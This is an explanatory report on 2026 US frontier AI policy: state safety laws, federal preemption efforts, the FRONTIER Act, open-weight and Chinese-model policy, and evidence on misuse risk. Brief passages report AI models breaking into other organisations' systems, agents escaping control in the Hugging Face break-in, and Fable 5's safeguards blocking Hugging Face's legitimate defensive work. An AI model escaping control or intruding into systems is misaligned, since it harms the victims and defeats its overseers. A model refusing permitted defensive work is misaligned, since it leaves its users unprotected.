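Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a report on each new model before or when releasing it. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. The law protects employees who warn about such risks. New York amended its act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's, so the two differ mainly in deadlines and penalties.

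| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, with the heaviest duties for developers that earn over $500 million a year | The same two thresholds |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None required | None required |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
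| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

These laws replace only part of what the 2023 order provided. Neither state requires companies to disclose planned training runs or the location of their computing clusters. But the frameworks and model reports are public, whereas the companies' reports to Biden's Commerce Department were confidential.

### What Trump ordered in December 2025

Trump complained of "50 discordant" state standards in the order, which Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full. He gave federal officials these tasks:

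1. **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.
2. **A list of state laws.** The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to pick out those the task force should challenge. The list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
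3. **Broadband money.** Congress created the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021 to extend fast internet. Commerce had 90 days to write a notice that denies states with listed laws any BEAD money not needed for building networks.
4. **Other grants.** Agencies had to consider whether they could give discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce it while they receive the money.
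5. **A disclosure standard.** Once Commerce identified the onerous laws, the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days to open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
6. **A statement on deception.** The head of the FTC had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
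7. **A bill.** Two White House advisers had to draft a national framework for Congress.

Trump told the advisers not to propose displacing state laws on child safety, most data centre matters or states' own use of AI. These exceptions cover only the proposed bill, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, though such a suit would fit badly with Trump's stated wish to protect children.

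### Why an order alone cannot preempt state law

The Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and rules that agencies make with power from Congress take precedence over state law. An executive order can override state law only if it uses power from one of these sources, and Trump cited no statute that lets a president cancel state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump therefore asked courts, agencies and Congress to override the state laws.

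The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in small crates. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the Court held that a law's effects outside the state do not by themselves make it invalid. California's AI law also applies to companies outside the state, but it treats them no worse than Californian ones.

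The task force has a better argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act on free speech grounds, because both make companies publish statements. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation. California can reply that a safety report on a product is closer to a warning label than to a political opinion. The same objection could defeat the federal disclosure standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider.

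The FCC has a more basic problem, because no statute gives it authority over AI models. Its powers cover communications services such as telephone and broadcasting. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to block state net neutrality laws, ruling that an agency cannot displace state rules in an area it has no power to regulate.

The FTC has broad authority over deceptive practices. Its theory is that a state law requiring a model to give false answers would force the company to deceive its customers, so the company could not obey both the state and the FTC. Trump's example was a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of people by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. He claimed the law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. The conflict is hard to prove,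 because a lender might comply with both laws by using a different model, or none. The theory also would not reach the main duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which require disclosure and do not regulate a model's answers.

A policy statement is also a weak way to override state law. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits, partly because the agency had announced that view without giving states a chance to comment.

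Whether the funding conditions are legal depends on what Congress wrote into each grant programme. A court would ask whether Congress let the agency add conditions and whether those conditions relate to the purpose of the money. Trump told Commerce to link AI laws to broadband by explaining how a patchwork of them threatens new networks. The link is weak, since an AI company's duty to report a safety incident does not affect where anyone lays cable. Trump told Commerce to write a condition barring states with onerous laws from the funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the order itself as barring them.

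### Lawsuits, a draft statement and a letter to Utah

The Justice Department and xAI both challenged Colorado's law in court, but the state replaced it before any judge ruled on the merits. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a new version based mainly on notices to consumers, which EPIC complained removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The litigation may have encouraged the change, but Colorado's politicians had been trying to soften the law since 2024.

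The FTC missed its March deadline. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft statement, which states that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In late November the statement was still a proposal, and no court had tested its preemption theory.

A White House letter opposing a Utah bill had a clearer result. HB 286, proposed by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required developers to publish safety plans if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue. On 12 February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill had passed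 a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

A letter of this kind sways only politicians who care about the White House's views. California kept its law, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's within days of Trump's order.

### The failed moratorium and the March framework

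Congress could preempt state AI laws by statute, and Republicans tried to in 2025. The House added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI but would not have created any federal safety rule.

The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership". EPIC called it "light on protection".

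### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order on testing frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broader bill. It combined federal safety duties with a three-year ban on certain state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as arguing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

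The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have covered developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue over $50 million. Those with revenue over $500 million would have needed audits twice a year by independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government. Companies that broke the audit rules would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Employees punished for reporting violations could have won reinstatement and double their lost pay. The draft would also have established CAISI by statute.

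People who wanted federal rules criticized the draft's ban on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but judged it harmful on balance because the ban was so sweeping. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, predicted that technology companies would use the ban to get state measures struck down in court. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft also did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

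American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a bargain in which the federal government controls how companies develop frontier models and states remain largely free to regulate how people use them. Under that bargain, a state could still punish a landlord who screens tenants with a biased model, but it could not set safety tests for the model's developer.

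### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill on 23 July, after revising them. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
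| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

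Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. But a company would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face.

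The bill also sets out how the government could stop a model. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the process would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and can then restrict it for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
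2. To continue, the Secretary issues a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. The order states what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered few of these protections when he cut off Anthropic's models in June. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign intelligence service, could still try to use export controls.

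*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, supports a clear numerical definition of catastrophic risk but argues that the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary act first and justify the order later. This is faster in an emergency, but a company could lose 45 days of sales to a mistaken order.

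Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for frontier risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare them. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate people who use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

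The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that by mid-September Congress had almost no chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterms. If the bill has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

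### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

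The result immediately weakened the case for preemption in the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline under which the act would preempt only state laws that protect people less than it does. She also wants audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

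A bill that leaves California's law standing would need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Trump wants preemption, so he would have little reason to sign the bill. If he vetoed it and every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

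Democrats also disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House in January and favours independently verified safety standards enforced with fines. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

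Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. These states could pass their own frontier AI laws while Congress negotiates, which would leave more state rules for a later federal act to displace.

### One national rule or 50 experiments?

Schruers argues that companies operating across the country need consistent rules. At a debate on 1 December, he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. He said that small businesses suffer most from such contradictions and that some may withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

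CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of frontier safety laws. The California and New York frontier laws have the same thresholds and impose similar duties, and neither puts its heaviest duties on small businesses. A company that has written a safety framework for California will have most of what New York requires.

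The better argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe would cross state borders, and that federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that states lack. Fiefia partly agrees. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He says he wrote his own frontier AI bill because Congress had not acted.

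Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", and AI policy offers some support for the idea. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports closely resemble those in SB 53. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it was due to take effect, which shows that states can also revise their AI rules. A national ban on state laws would stop such experiments, and Fiefia objects that even three years "is a lifetime in AI".

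Trahan's floor would let states continue to experiment, but companies could still face different rules in each state. The floor would also be hard to apply. If a state demanded incident reports sooner than the federal act but let companies leave more information out, a court would have to decide whether the state law was more protective. Butler prefers that Congress adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard, which would leave states less reason to add their own.

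### Durable, but slow to correct

Trump revoked the 2023 order on the day he took office. A president could not do that to an act of Congress, but its effect would still depend partly on the executive branch. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum standards and license the verification organisations. An official who disliked the law could set low standards and rarely investigate. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue companies for violations.

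Executive action is faster than legislation. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give existing large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits.

Mistakes in a statute also last longer. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods allowed a company to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, the company would have no duties under the act until Congress amended it. The bill's original version might also stop states from regulating that model, whereas Trahan's floor would probably let them.

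The audit section of the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. That would have given lawmakers a reason to revise the rules, but it would also have let opponents end the audits by blocking a vote.

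## What is the case for open release, and how has federal policy treated it?

Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, but neither stopped American developers from publishing model weights. Biden ordered a study of published weights in 2023, and in 2024 his Commerce Department advised against restricting them. In 2025 Trump made the spread of American open models a federal policy goal. His officials have had more trouble deciding what to do about Chinese open models, which many American companies run because they are cheap.

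### From Biden's consultation to Trump's action plan

Section 4.6 of the 2023 order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises presidents on communications policy, handled both tasks. It opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 with a request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

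NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the release of model weights, accept or promote it, or hold off while it collected evidence and prepared to respond to particular dangers. Its July 2024 report recommended holding off.

NTIA found too little evidence about the marginal risk of open weights to justify restrictions at the time, but it did not conclude that open weights were safe. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. NTIA wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some future class of models if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. It admitted that it had "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). People who cite the report to support open release today are therefore relying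 on a judgement about the models of 2024.

Trump's revocation of the 2023 order changed little for open release, because the report was only advice and there was no restriction to repeal. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had also exempted published weights.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) devotes a section to encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. FedScoop quotes its statement that "we need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." Trump's advisers expected such models to become global standards in some areas of business and research, which would give them "geostrategic" value. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It calls on agencies to help start-ups and universities get computing power, and on NTIA to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. Developers could publish open weights under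 both administrations, but Biden's officials had asked whether the weights were dangerous enough to restrict, while Trump's saw them as a way to spread American technology.

### What to do about Chinese models

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat leading American models on some benchmarks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers if they had stolen American technology through distillation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Officials also considered banning Chinese models. They preferred to ban particular models rather than all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which relies on the New York Times.

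A Department of Homeland Security order, public since October, bars the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. By late November the administration was still weighing its options for private companies, including whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report. Such a rule would have to address models built on other models. Cursor, a popular coding tool, based its own model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a company that uses Cursor may be running a Chinese-derived model without knowing it.

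On 20 November two Republican House committee chairs published the results of a seven-month investigation. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and federal agencies as early customers.

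Four days later a White House official told Reuters that Trump's "clear and long-standing policy" was "strong support" for open-weight models. So far this support has required little of the government. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, mentions no support beyond public statements from officials such as Kratsios and an exemption from government testing. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

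### Could a 30-day review cover a downloadable model?

The June 2026 order defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability, not by how its developer releases it. But on 4 August, White House officials told companies that the testing framework would exclude open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. People familiar with the framework told CNN that the exclusion applied "at least for now" (*Open vs. closed*, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American media reports, adds that an exempt model could face review later if its abilities increased sharply. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources, and the public cannot check them against the framework, which is secret.

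A review of an open-weight model could start like any other, with the developer giving the government access and holding back the weights for up to 30 days. The next stage would be harder because, under the order, selected partners then get the model before the public does. A closed developer can let a bank use a model through the developer's servers and cut off access if something goes wrong. If an open developer sent the bank the weights, a single leak would amount to a public release. The open developer could host the model itself until release day, but a small one might not have enough servers.

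Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline and repair it, but an open developer cannot do that to copies others have downloaded. A check before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one, which makes the exemption hard to defend on security grounds alone.

The administration had practical reasons for it. A Chinese developer is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the National Security Agency, so the review would mainly slow down American open models. The Decoder also reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks in the summer. That gap may have closed by September, when an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees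 behind the November report. The unnamed developer may compete with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

### Who supports open release, and what they gain

Talk of a ban on Chinese models prompted two public letters in one week of July. More than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 22 July, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, 25 organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". They included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Mozilla. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, by Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid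 Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

| Who | Position in 2026 | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chief executive Jensen Huang wants both open and closed frontier models | More companies running models means more buyers for its chips |
| Meta | Signed the letter, and Mark Zuckerberg made his own call for open models in August | Earns most of its money from advertising, so cheap models threaten it less |
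| Microsoft and Google | Microsoft signed at once, Google DeepMind later | Both sell access to open models through their cloud services |
| Start-ups and their investors | Oppose a ban | Cheap models to build on, and less dependence on large rivals |
| University researchers | Benefit from open release, whatever their view of policy | Models they could not afford to train |
| OpenAI | Signed later, but reportedly lobbies in private against Chinese open models | Sells closed models and faces pressure on prices |
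| Anthropic | Declined to sign, and wants mandatory reviews of open and closed models | Sells closed models and faces the same pressure |

OpenAI's position is the hardest to determine. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026), while the New York Times reported private lobbying to restrict Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but this overstates the divide because Microsoft resells OpenAI's models on its cloud.

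### Research and independent scrutiny

A researcher who has a model's weights can study how its parameters produce an answer, retrain it to see which safeguards fail, and repeat another team's experiment on the same version. A company that only sells access can change or withdraw a model during a study. New America's Open Technology Institute counted research and public safety among the benefits of open models in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024).

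Open weights reveal less than open-source software does, because a programmer can read source code but not billions of numbers. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a standard definition of open source, therefore also asks for the code and detailed information about the data. Unlike open-source licences, some new Chinese open-weight licences make large commercial users negotiate a separate agreement, the House committees found.

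Publishing weights also doesn't reveal how the developer tested the model or what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, yet both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A developer can publish its models' weights and still stay silent about such incidents.

The House committees add that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the committees "a bit handwavy" here, since any AI system might have hidden flaws. He is right, and testers who have the weights can at least search for flaws for as long as they like. But searching costs money, and most businesses that download a model will not do it.

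### Competition and lower prices

The signatories of the July letter argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, fears that a crackdown would hurt companies with "a fighting chance of disrupting some of the incumbents".

Prices are their best evidence. When companies buy access over the internet, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the House committees. At that ratio, a company that spends $30,000 a month on an American model would pay $1,000 for the same number of tokens from a Chinese one, or $3,000 if the Chinese model needed three times as many tokens to do the work. But that ratio is the top of the range, and the committees did not estimate what it costs a company to run an open model on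 its own machines.

Adoption is high but hard to measure. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may make open models look more popular than they are, but they also exclude companies that run open models themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It had paid the developers nothing. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by CNN, 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years.

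The committees reply that these prices are artificial. They found that leading Chinese developers lose a lot of money and survive on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They also think much of the Chinese progress comes from distilling American models, so the low prices partly reflect research that American companies paid for. If the committees are right, some of the savings would disappear once the subsidies ended, and until then American developers would have less money to build the next frontier model. That is a good argument against unfair copying and subsidies, but not against an American company publishing weights it trained itself. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still gave lower costs as one of its main reasons when it asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers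 to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Control over data and systems

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models assist in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison. It has also said it relies overwhelmingly on American models. Pierre Stock of Mistral, a French developer of open models, told CNN that such models especially appeal to banks and other companies in regulated industries.

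An open model that runs on a company's own server does not have to send any data to its developer. Even the House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The company can also keep using the model for as long as it likes. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June because of a letter from the Commerce Department, but the government could not have disabled a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers by sending a similar letter to Qwen's developer.

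But owning a copy does not make a company independent. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system. The copy also becomes outdated, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, so the next version may come on worse terms or not at all.

The committees compare the situation to that of Huawei. Congress later paid $5 billion to remove network equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, both Chinese companies. The comparison works for the cost of switching but less well for control, because a company can run a model on an isolated server without updates from its maker. Doing this takes skill, though. DoorDash checks that model files have not changed, allows only secure file formats and treats all model output as untrusted, while a small business may take none of these precautions.

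### Defence against cyberattacks

The best case for open models in security comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish its defensive work from an attack. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports his account.

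Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) treats the same incident as a test of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's opposing view that open models become harder to control as they improve. The incident seems a poor test of that view, since the attacking agents came from OpenAI's internal tests. Nvidia replied that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems".

Anthropic could have verified Hugging Face's identity and relaxed the safeguards for it, which would have solved the problem without publishing any weights. Selected partners already had this kind of access to Mythos. But a company under attack cannot wait for approval, and if it was not approved in advance, an open model, which attackers can also download, may be its only option. Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai, so the same company made the model that helped Hugging Face and the one that alarmed the House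 committees two months later.

### Concentration of power

NTIA credited open weights with moving control of the AI market away from a few large developers. On safety, the July signatories argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a handful of them increases the risk.

Open release also limits a government's control over who can use a model. The political favouritism that critics of the June 2026 order fear is possible only while someone controls access. Once a developer has published the weights, a newspaper or an opposition party can run the model without anyone's permission.

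Power in AI comes from chips as well as weights. Running a very large model takes expensive chips, and training a successor takes thousands of them. Nvidia sells most of those chips, and in August it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. It has also invested in Reflection AI, an American developer that released its first open-weight model in October, according to Știrile ProTV's *De ce Trump şi JD Vance au intervenit personal*. Open models could weaken OpenAI and Anthropic while leaving much of the market dependent on Nvidia.

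Huang's political position shows how much influence Nvidia already has. He resigned in early November over reports about his private life, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance intervened. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the two men did so partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

### American or Chinese models abroad

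Trump's action plan assumes that foreign businesses and universities will build on someone's open models, and that the United States benefits if they choose American ones. Huang makes the same case from the customer's side, arguing that open models "enable sovereignty", according to Fortune (2026). A country that runs a model on its own servers does not depend on an American company to keep selling it access.

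China has similar aims. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy have described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence, according to the House committees. These documents are good evidence of what Beijing wants but weaker evidence that the strategy will work, because a user can retrain a Chinese model or replace it with a competitor's.

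The most popular open models are Chinese, which complicates federal support for open release. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab have published American ones, but Uren thinks they are not as good. Supporting open weights in general therefore also helps Moonshot and Alibaba, at least for now. If American companies published better weights, Chinese companies could still download and learn from them.

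The committees want to improve the American models by providing public computing power and giving American open-weight developers lawful access to the best closed models for training. This would in effect legalise distillation by American developers while punishing it abroad. It could narrow the gap quickly, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping to train cheaper competitors, so the committees would have to persuade or compensate them.

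## What is the case for restricting frontier systems, and can restriction work?

Supporters of restriction usually reason in four steps:

1. Some AI capabilities let a small number of people do serious harm.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
4. Governments and developers should therefore limit access to the most capable models until defences catch up.

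Restriction means any policy that limits who may obtain or use a frontier model, from a two-week delay to a licence. Few people dispute that published weights cannot be recalled. People mostly disagree about how much harm an open model enables beyond what people could already do, and whether a delay gives defenders enough time to do anything useful.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add, because a criminal can already find hacking tools online and a would-be terrorist can read a biology textbook. The Commerce Department used the same standard in its advice to Biden that July.

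*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises how such an analysis works:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
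6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven common kinds of misuse and found weak evidence of marginal risk for several of them. They gave the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities as one example of low marginal risk. That judgement was reasonable in early 2024, but Claude Mythos Preview has made it hard to defend. They did expect the risk to change as models and defences improved.

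Judging models by marginal risk also has a weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to boiling a frog slowly. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available, every release looks acceptable. But if each release raised the total risk by 10%, the risk after ten releases would be 2.6 times what it was. The report's remedy is to set a fixed limit on tolerable risk first, then compare each model with that limit.

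### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners with risky laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

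The researchers let 76 participants use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. The AI group did get further through the work. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other group. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to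 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its results still make a very large effect unlikely for beginners using models from mid-2025. They are much weaker evidence about trained scientists, who could ask better questions and spot wrong answers, or about the models of late 2026. The trial also compared AI with the internet and did not compare open models with closed ones. An open-weight model weaker than the ones in the trial would probably have helped beginners even less.

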